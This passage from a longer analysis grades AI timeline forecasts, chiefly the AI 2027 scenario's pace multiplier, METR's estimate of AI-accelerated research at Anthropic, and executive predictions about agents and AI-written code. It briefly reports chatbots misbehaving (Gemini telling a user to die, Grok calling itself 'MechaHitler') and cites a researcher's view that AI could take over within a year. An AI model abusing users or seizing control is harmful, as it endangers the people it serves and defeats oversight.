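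One remedy is to ask for predictions that come due sooner. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date but wishes the company had also predicted what would happen on the way there. Redwood rewords Anthropic's prediction so that it can be proven wrong, and gives it about a 6% chance. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, that result will favor Redwood's forecast over a hypothetical 50% forecast by 0.94 ÷ 0.50, or 1.88 to 1.

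Forecasters also change their minds, so a grader has to specify which forecast is being scored. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. If AGI arrives in 2028, those two forecasts will get quite different scores.

### The pace multiplier

None of these scores works well on a story like *AI 2027*, because it gives no probabilities for most of its events. The AI Futures Project uses a different method, which Kokotajlo described in its August update. The forecaster writes a detailed account of the future, waits, and checks whether events are "roughly on track" or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are on track, the forecaster estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the story and adjusts the remaining dates.

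That relative speed is the pace multiplier:

pace = scenario time covered ÷ real time elapsed

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October, according to the AI Futures Project. The actual rise took six months instead of two, so it happened at 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, of the predicted pace.

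The authors graded valuation at 0.44, according to Lifland's comment on Second Thoughts. Counting in whole months here could easily explain the difference. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April, 181 days before 1 October. The first of June is 59 days after publication and the thirtieth is 88, so the pace is 0.33 using the start of June and 0.49 using the end.

To project a later milestone, the forecaster divides the remaining scenario time by the pace:

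expected date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

For a milestone that the story puts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, the results are:

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | January 2027 |
| 0.90 | 23 | March 2027 |
| 0.75 | 28 | August 2027 |
| 0.65 | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.60 | 35 | March 2028 |
| 0.33 | 64 | August 2030 |

The authors use the same formula. In February they used a pace of 0.65 and concluded that the story's whole advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The formula gives December 2027 to June 2029. In August they used a pace of 0.75 and got mid-2027 for the Automated Coder.

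A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the authors were too optimistic, because the story moved faster than their own median forecasts. If we count from April 2025 to the middle of each forecast year, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 for AGI implies a pace of 0.69, and Lifland's median of 2031 implies 0.36. The pace of 0.65 that they measured in February was therefore close to what Kokotajlo had expected and almost twice as fast as Lifland had expected.

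### One pace for the whole story

The projection assumes that a delay grows in proportion to the time that passes. If an event due after four months takes five, the pace is 0.8, and a milestone due after 21 months should take about 26. If the delay is a one-off, the milestone would take 22 months. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* argued about this in October 2025, when AI's test scores were about a month behind the story. One projected 26 to 28 months but wondered whether small delays might compound, since later progress in the story depends on AI helping with research by a certain time. Another objected that one late prediction doesn't mean all the others will be late by the same factor.

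The forecast didn't quite assume a constant pace either. It allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and in February this adjustment moved the start of the advance from late 2027 to mid-2028.

The pace of a single item can be unsteady, as valuations show. Lifland graded them at 0.44 and a few months later judged them about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the story has for April 2026. If they caught up that month, they covered ten months of the story in the six months after October, a pace of 1.67. A private company's valuation tends to jump when it raises money, so the result depends on whether the grader looks just before or just after a funding round.

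The measured pace also depends on which scores are counted. By the end of August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen 2.5 points from its starting level, when *AI 2027* required a rise of 13. Assuming linear progress, that is 0.19 times the forecast pace. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* counted scores from programs that make several attempts in parallel and found that agents had gained 12 points in six months when the forecast required 15 in five, or 0.67 times the forecast pace.

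The grader then has to combine the scores for individual predictions. In February, averaging over categories gave 0.58 to 0.66, but the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but the choice matters because 0.58 moves the January 2027 milestone to April 2028, while 0.84 moves it only to May 2027.

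For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions and arrived at 0.7 to 0.9. In the discussion of that update, one of them said they should perhaps have left out public awareness of AI too, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates.

Averaging also hides slow items. If one item moves at full pace and another at half, their mean pace is 0.75, which turns 21 months into 28. Projected separately, they take 21 and 42 months, with a mean of 31.5. If the milestone needs both, it arrives after 42 months.

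The multiplier is most misleading when the starting point was wrong. In February, AI's speed-up of software research received a pace of only 0.17, which would delay the January 2027 milestone until 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained on Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from correcting the starting level. They had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and it had since grown at about the rate they expected. On that reading, progress was about eight months behind schedule and would stay that far behind, so the milestone would arrive around September 2027. The August update acknowledges that a "pace" isn't a natural description of this item.

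### Late or wrong?

The AI Futures Project defends the multiplier mainly on the grounds that it keeps information which a verdict of "miss" would lose. Suppose two scenarios both predict an Automated Coder in January 2027, but events are moving at 0.9 times the predicted pace in one and 0.1 times in the other. Both predictions will miss, but if those paces held, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2027 in the first case and in 2042 in the second. One reader of the project's blog thought a number for the size of the miss was more useful than the original prediction. The project gives the number only modest weight in its own forecasting. Kokotajlo made his August forecast just one month earlier because of it.

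The defence works as long as somebody has seriously asked whether events are "veering off", since any measurable progress gives a pace above zero, and any pace above zero gives a date. Suppose AI has covered 13 months of the story by December 2026. That is a pace of 0.65, which puts the milestone 12 months away. If AI then stops improving altogether, ten months later the pace has fallen to 0.43 and the milestone is 18 months away. After another ten months, it is 25 months away. Each calculation is correct, and a forecaster who reported only the latest date could keep calling the scenario late indefinitely.

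Graders can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would count as a refutation. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Aschenbrenner's essay by stating what evidence would reverse each verdict. If the wait gets longer from one grading to the next, as in the example, that should count against *AI 2027*.

Events that happen in the wrong order should be scored separately from pace, because a slower pace delays everything without changing the sequence. *AI 2027 Tracker* argues that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. If so, no single pace can describe what is happening, and part of the scenario's account of causes is wrong. Events that either happen or don't should also be scored separately. In *AI 2027*, for example, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, and the scenario's own authors call that section "more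 of a miss".

The clearest test would be a final deadline. The milestone predicted for January 2027 would arrive in April 2028 at the lowest pace in the authors' summary ranges, 0.58, and in March 2027 at the highest, 0.9. If no company has an Automated Coder by May 2028, even though the measured pace has stayed in that range and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, "late" will no longer be a good description, because benchmarks, revenue and computing power will have grown roughly as predicted without producing the predicted result.

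## How the dates in AI 2027 have fared

*AI 2027* divides 2025 and 2026 into five periods, and the last of them, late 2026, has just fallen due. Measured against events up to early December 2026, they come out as follows:

| Period | Chapter title | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Stumbling Agents | Description right, test scores late |
| Late 2025 | The World's Most Expensive AI | Spending about right, leader's head start too long |
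| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Right about coding agents, unclear about research |
| Mid-2026 | China Wakes Up | Main event hasn't happened |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | Revenue ahead, share prices far behind, jobs partly right |

### 2025

AI 2027 dates the world's "first glimpse of AI agents" to mid-2025. In the scenario, advertisements call the agents personal assistants, but few people use them. Coding agents take instructions over Slack or Teams, and research agents spend half an hour searching the internet. Even the better agents are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

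Most of these predictions came true. OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. Such agents did struggle to find users, as AI Futures Project noted when it graded the scenario in February 2026. Programmers let coding agents work more independently, though not especially through Slack or Teams. But some of the predictions needed little foresight. When the scenario came out, OpenAI's Operator could already use a computer, and the coding agent Devin cost $500 a month.

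The numerical forecasts were less accurate. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but they scored 74.5%. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on this benchmark. They expected a score of 88% by the end of that year, and the best was 81%. Agents reached 65% on OSWorld about five weeks later than AI 2027 predicted.

In the late 2025 chapter, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres and is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It trains Agent-1, a model that is "great at helping with AI research". Computing power grew roughly as predicted, except that, by the AI Futures Project's best guess, no company had trained a model with substantially more of it than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, before the scenario was published. AI was helping a lot with coding, but not as much with the rest of AI research.

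The lead was also much shorter than in the story. The AI Futures Project put it at zero to two months, and one reader of the grading doubted that anyone was in the lead, since different companies were ahead at different things. This error could matter in later chapters, where OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, because a company whose rivals are two months behind can't do that for long without losing customers.

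AI 2027 also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Its authors list this as a possible counterexample, but the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's.

### Early and mid-2026

In AI 2027, AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster at the start of 2026. Agent-1 works like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and people who learn to manage it automate the routine parts of their jobs. This description of Agent-1 fits the real coding agents of early 2026 fairly well, and customers were paying for them. According to AI Futures Project, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, five times its rate five months earlier.

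The 50% is harder to grade. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source developers took longer over tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate of coding uplift was 2x. Even if that figure is right, AI research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A reader of the February grading pointed out that the individual estimates published with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%.

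The mid-2026 chapter is the scenario's clearest failure so far. In it, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. The country's AI companies share their discoveries, more than 80% of new AI chips go to a development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and a single group uses almost half of China's AI computing power. In August the authors conceded that they would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a one-year retrospective, had already found China "noticeably absent" in April, though it allowed that Chinese efforts might not be public.

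Some of the chapter's smaller estimates did better. The chapter puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones. In August the authors measured a gap of about four months, though they thought that figure might be too low. They still considered 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI computing power. But they doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as OpenBrain, which by that point in the scenario can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees.

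The missing Chinese project doesn't change the dates for agents much, since OpenBrain's progress in 2026 doesn't depend on it. It is more of a problem for the 2027 chapters, where an arms race with China drives many of the decisions.

### Late 2026

The chapter for late 2026 opens with a cheap new model, Agent-1-mini, and says that AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". The table adds three numerical year-end targets that the authors listed in February.

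| Claim for late 2026 | Position by early December | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market up 30% in 2026 | S&P 500 up about 14% on 6 October and 7% on 27 November | Almost certainly wrong |
| Job market for junior software engineers "in turmoil" | Fewer young developers in work, cause disputed | Partly right |
| 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington | Not in the authors' gradings, the last of which came in August | Ungraded |
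| Defense Department "quietly begins" hiring OpenBrain directly | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 | Early, and not quiet |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year | Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year | Ahead |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times faster | METR's November estimate implies at least this | Ahead, if METR is right |
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable | Can't be checked |

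AI 2027 has the stock market rising by 30% this year, which would take the S&P 500 from about 6,850 to 8,900. The index would have to rise by 22% from its level on 27 November to reach that by the end of the year. The scenario also has the companies that integrate AI best leading the rise, so the claim is a test of whether investors expect AI to pay off, which many of them doubted in the autumn.

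AI 2027 gives no figure for what would count as a job market "in turmoil". In January, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) presented payroll data in which the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20% since late 2022. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, and thinks AI may be part of the reason. By October, Goldman Sachs was also blaming AI for weaker hiring, particularly of younger workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market in July.

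These findings are compatible if AI is hurting a group too small to show up much in national figures. "Turmoil" seems about right for young programmers. The scenario's explanation, that AIs "can do everything taught by a CS degree", is less well supported, because the payroll data stop in September 2025 and most of the fall they show came before coding agents worked well.

AI 2027 correctly predicted that the Pentagon would deal directly with a leading AI company, but dated this more than a year too late. Its account of 2026 also includes nothing like the dispute that arose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to FutureSearch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 because it had refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its own contract.

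### Averages and a mistaken graph

In February, the AI Futures Project judged that most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace and estimated that progress on the quantitative ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, whereas outside forecasters had underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

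The 65% is an average over categories, which gives computing power less weight than a plain average of the 15 predictions does. The plain average is higher, at 75%, because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53% ((15 × 0.75 − 7) ÷ 8).

The grade for METR's time horizons depends on whether they are compared with the intended curve or the published one. The published chart was meant to show how horizons would grow if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, but its curve was drawn incorrectly and rose too fast. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve and 0.66 times the pace of the published one. If those paces held, the superhuman coder would arrive in February 2027 based on the intended curve, or March 2028 based on the published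 one.

The intended curve is better for forecasting because it represents what the AI 2027 model implied. The published curve is fairer for judging AI 2027's record, since readers could not have known about the other. The authors reported both numbers and added that their newer model would have given a pace between the two.

In August they raised the overall figure to 70–90%, but they had also dropped the 2025 benchmark and computing predictions from the list, so the increase doesn't show that AI sped up by that much. Their largest error was now about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they believed people were paying far more attention than a year earlier. One reader trusted the survey more, replying that the authors mostly hear from people who follow AI.

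### FutureSearch and the tracker

In April 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters built their own version of the scenario's timelines model. Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, the latest of anyone involved, and the scenario "felt farfetched" to them. The retrospective, written a year later, lists parallels between the scenario and real events that its writer finds unnerving.

The best of these predictions is about hacking, where AI 2027 got both the event and its cause right. In the scenario, training an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's testers attributed this to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which is close to the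 scenario's explanation.

Other parallels are looser. FutureSearch compares Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to only about 40 organisations with OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-2 internal. But Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, while only a few hundred people and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. FutureSearch also compares the government's attack on Anthropic with a passage in which officials sideline "AI safety sympathizers" inside the leading company, though that passage involves a handful of employees rather than a whole company.

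A list of parallels doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the details that failed to match. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. Although its tone changed much more, it moved its forecast by only a year, from 2032 to 2031, because the research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government that it had predicted still seemed real.

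The tracker of 53 predictions is more systematic, and it rates about half of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. AI agents gather evidence for it every week, and the person who runs it approves each change of status. Its claim that risks are arriving before capabilities rests mainly on two examples. SWE-bench scores are behind the scenario's schedule, while Mythos arrived early with hacking skills that the scenario gives to Agent-2 in early 2027.

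Part of that contrast comes from how the tracker classifies skill at finding security flaws, which is itself a capability. The pattern also may not have lasted, since by November the authors believed that speeding up AI research, the most important capability in the story, was ahead of schedule too.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

That belief rests mainly on one report. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

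The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval assumes METR chose the right way to analyse the scores. With other reasonable choices, such as different estimates of how hard the tests are, the result ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

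The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but doubts how far it applies to more complex work. Any forecast about office agents based on the index has the same limit.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the acceleration. Other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR put AI's share at about 80%, which it called a guess.

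Readers can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

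An earlier statement by Anthropic shows how much a reader can lose this way. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the estimate was.

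In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

### From 2029 back to 2027

AI 2027's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Researchers at AI companies who had long predicted early automation were also standing by their predictions, which the authors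 counted as slight evidence for earlier dates.

The November forecast was about different milestones, and news reports of the change are easy to misread if the milestones run together.

| Milestone | What it requires, roughly | Forecasts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its human coders than its coding AI | Kokotajlo: late 2029, then mid-2028 (April). Lifland: early 2032, then mid-2030 (April) |
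| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task that the best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | FutureSearch: 2032, then 2031 (April) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August). All the authors: likely in 2027 (November) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All the authors: 35–65% before 2028 (November) |

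A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to meet the test for an Automated Coder. So when Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, they implied that an Automated Coder would probably arrive by the end of that year, at least half a year before Kokotajlo's April date and more than two years before Lifland's. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The authors now call for a pause or a much slower pace, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

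METR's report was the largest reason for the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, or roughly the level the scenario reaches in April 2027.

AI 2027 mostly gives figures for algorithmic progress alone. In the scenario, AI makes that progress three times faster in January 2027 and four times faster in March. But AI 2027 attributes about half of past progress to computing power, so it equates the fourfold figure with only about a doubling of overall progress. METR's 1.7 is an overall figure, so it should be compared with that doubling.

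In February, the speed-up of software research was the slowest item in the grading, at 0.17 times the predicted pace. In November it was five months ahead, or about 1.26 times the predicted pace, because AI would have covered 24 months of the scenario in 19. Most of that change can't have come from AI suddenly improving. The authors relied on surveys and their own guesses in February, and on METR's analysis of test scores in November. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, AI's part of the speed-up would make it only 1.24 times as fast, and the lead over the scenario would disappear.

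### Replies to the November forecast

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to think that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. One objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The model behind the forecasts treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one more milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect a long wait usually think that something else will hold it up, such as collecting data on work outside AI research. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so they have no reason to change their minds because of its report.

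This is a strong objection to the 35–65% estimate for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and it is directly relevant to whether agents will soon be able to do ordinary office jobs. It doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to be good at AI research.

Tadepalli's other objection is that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out training as an important cause, but AI companies also use chips to run experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI's share is smaller than 80%, and progress will keep its present speed only while Anthropic can keep adding chips. Because so much of the evidence is redacted, outsiders can't tell how far METR allowed for this.

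The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is closer to the authors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. One answer is that METR, unlike the two companies, does not sell AI.

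Some outsiders were more alarmed than the authors. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

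## How dates set by companies and other optimistic writers have fared

The AI Futures Project defines the terms in its forecasts and grades the forecasts afterwards. The heads of AI companies mostly give their dates in blog posts, interviews and livestreams, and they sell the product whose arrival they predict. Their exact wording matters because news reports often drop the hedges.

### Agents in the workforce in 2025

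In January 2025, Altman said that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially" change companies' output. He hedged the prediction twice, with "we believe" and "may". NDTV quoted the sentence correctly, but its first line said he had predicted that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025.

Weil's claim was firmer and easier to test. Newport quotes him as saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as paperwork and hotel bookings. OpenAI released an agent for such errands that July. In one of Newport's examples, it spent 14 minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

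When the year was over, Newport said of both claims that "none of that ended up happening". Newport mainly argues that other kinds of work never got an equivalent of Claude Code, and also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred to speak of the decade of the agent.

This verdict is fair to Weil but too harsh on Altman. Newport counts Claude Code among the achievements of "previous years", but according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company launched it as a research preview in February 2025. Before then, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By October the share was around half. The amount of code merged per engineer, flat since 2021, began to climb in 2025.

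So at least one company, Anthropic, used an agent in 2025 that materially changed its output. Anthropic is an unusual case because it makes the agent, Claude Code, but outside customers were also paying for it that year.

Whether Altman was right therefore depends on the occupation. In 2025, a programmer could give an agent a multi-step task and often get working code back, but someone who wanted a hotel room was usually better off booking it themselves. Call centres are harder to judge. Newport discusses an op-ed in which the educator Sal Khan reports hearing that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of one centre's employees, though in Khan's account they had not yet replaced anyone.

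### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known numerical prediction in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more cautious about AI writing essentially all of the code, saying that "we may be" in that world in twelve months. The deadlines were therefore June to September 2025 for 90% of code and March 2026 for essentially all of it.

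Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and the answer changes the result a great deal:

| Whose code | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (merged lines) | About 50% in October | More than 80% in May |
| Companies surveyed by DX | 22% in the fourth quarter | 27.4% in the first quarter, 51.9% in the second |

The October figure for Anthropic is an outsider's estimate from the post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with employees. The share was about 90% on a minority of teams. It would also be closer to 90% across the company if the count included single-use scripts, but people don't usually include those when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

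Amodei had meanwhile declared success. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though the lower end of that range would fall short of his prediction. The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's head, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. The post's author blames Amodei more than the journalists, and points out that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

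Anthropic has since published a better figure, tracing more than 80% of the lines merged into production in May 2026 to Claude. That figure probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The company's leaders estimate 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The prediction missed its deadline even at Anthropic. In October the post's author expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, which is 0.4 to 0.67 times the pace implied by Amodei's outer limit of six months. That is a bad miss for a six-month forecast, though many programmers would have found 80% in 14 months just as hard to believe.

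The author also tried to score the missed forecast. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he gave the milestone about a 65% chance of arriving within six months and a 35% chance of not arriving by then, which is what happened. A rival who had given the miss an 80% chance would have assigned 2.3 times as much probability to the outcome (0.80 ÷ 0.35). The author, who had predicted a miss, claims a little over one bit of credit, or odds slightly better than 2 to 1.

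For the industry as a whole, the prediction failed by a wide margin. DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, found in data from 135,000 developers that AI wrote 22% of merged code in the last quarter of 2025. The Information asked Claude to assess the prediction in autumn 2025, and Claude gave it an F.

The industry's share of AI-authored code then nearly doubled in a single quarter, from 27.4% to a preliminary 51.9%, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). The second figure comes from more than 400 companies. Developers reported these shares themselves, and DX interprets them as the portion of coding work that people hand to AI, so they aren't exactly comparable with Anthropic's count of lines. If the figures are taken at face value, other companies reached 50% about seven months after Anthropic did. That delay is short compared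 with the one for electric motors, which suggests that adoption can be quick when a tool fits into the way people already work.

None of these percentages directly measures saved labour. The evaluation headed *Dario Amodei* called the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A reader replied that lines are the natural meaning of "amount of code". Both have a point. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using an agent that adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the team's work.

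Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If 20% of that code wasn't attributed to Claude, that portion was still 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). Some of it was Claude's work that the company failed to trace, so engineers weren't necessarily typing more than before, but Claude's share isn't enough to conclude that they were typing less. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

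Some engineers had AI write more of their code than the average. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code in more than two months. Cherny isn't a typical programmer, but this was two months before the deadline for AI to write "essentially all" code, and it would have been remarkable for any programmer a year earlier.

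Amodei's caveats were more accurate than his date. He said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, and that this arrangement would make them more productive while it lasted.

He made a much larger prediction at the same event, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. He said models would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including remote work that takes weeks or months, in "another two years, three years, maybe four". That means between March 2027 and March 2029, so the prediction isn't due yet. In November 2026 the best agent still failed on more than half the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

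### OpenAI's research intern

In late October 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had set "internal goals" of an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". In a livestream the day before, he had called both dates "plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

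A goal is a weaker claim than a forecast, because a company may set a goal that it expects to miss. "Plausible" could describe an event with a 30% chance. Altman also didn't define "intern" in his post.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The most quoted evidence was that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

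This figure measures how long the agents ran, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every day that humans work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates it as 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day. A researcher who kept four agents running for a little over six hours would reach that total even if all four produced nothing.

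OpenAI's other evidence is more informative and less favorable. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction. But these tasks take at most one working day, and the definition includes some that take a few days, which presumably need more help. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

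The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase. It expects research overall to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. It accepted that the numbers were probably accurate, but suggested that a better test would be whether improved models start arriving faster than before.

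Altman's September goal counts as met, but it would have been difficult to miss, because agents that could do some well-defined research tasks with help already existed when he set it. OpenAI published the least evidence about the hard part of the definition, which is the tasks that take a few days.

OpenAI has kept its date of March 2028 and reports "strong progress". Kahn describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. That would require the high-level planning that agents at OpenAI hardly did in August. OpenAI's date is still later than the one from the AI Futures Project, a group that wants a pause. The group now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher, which sounds at least as demanding, is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down.

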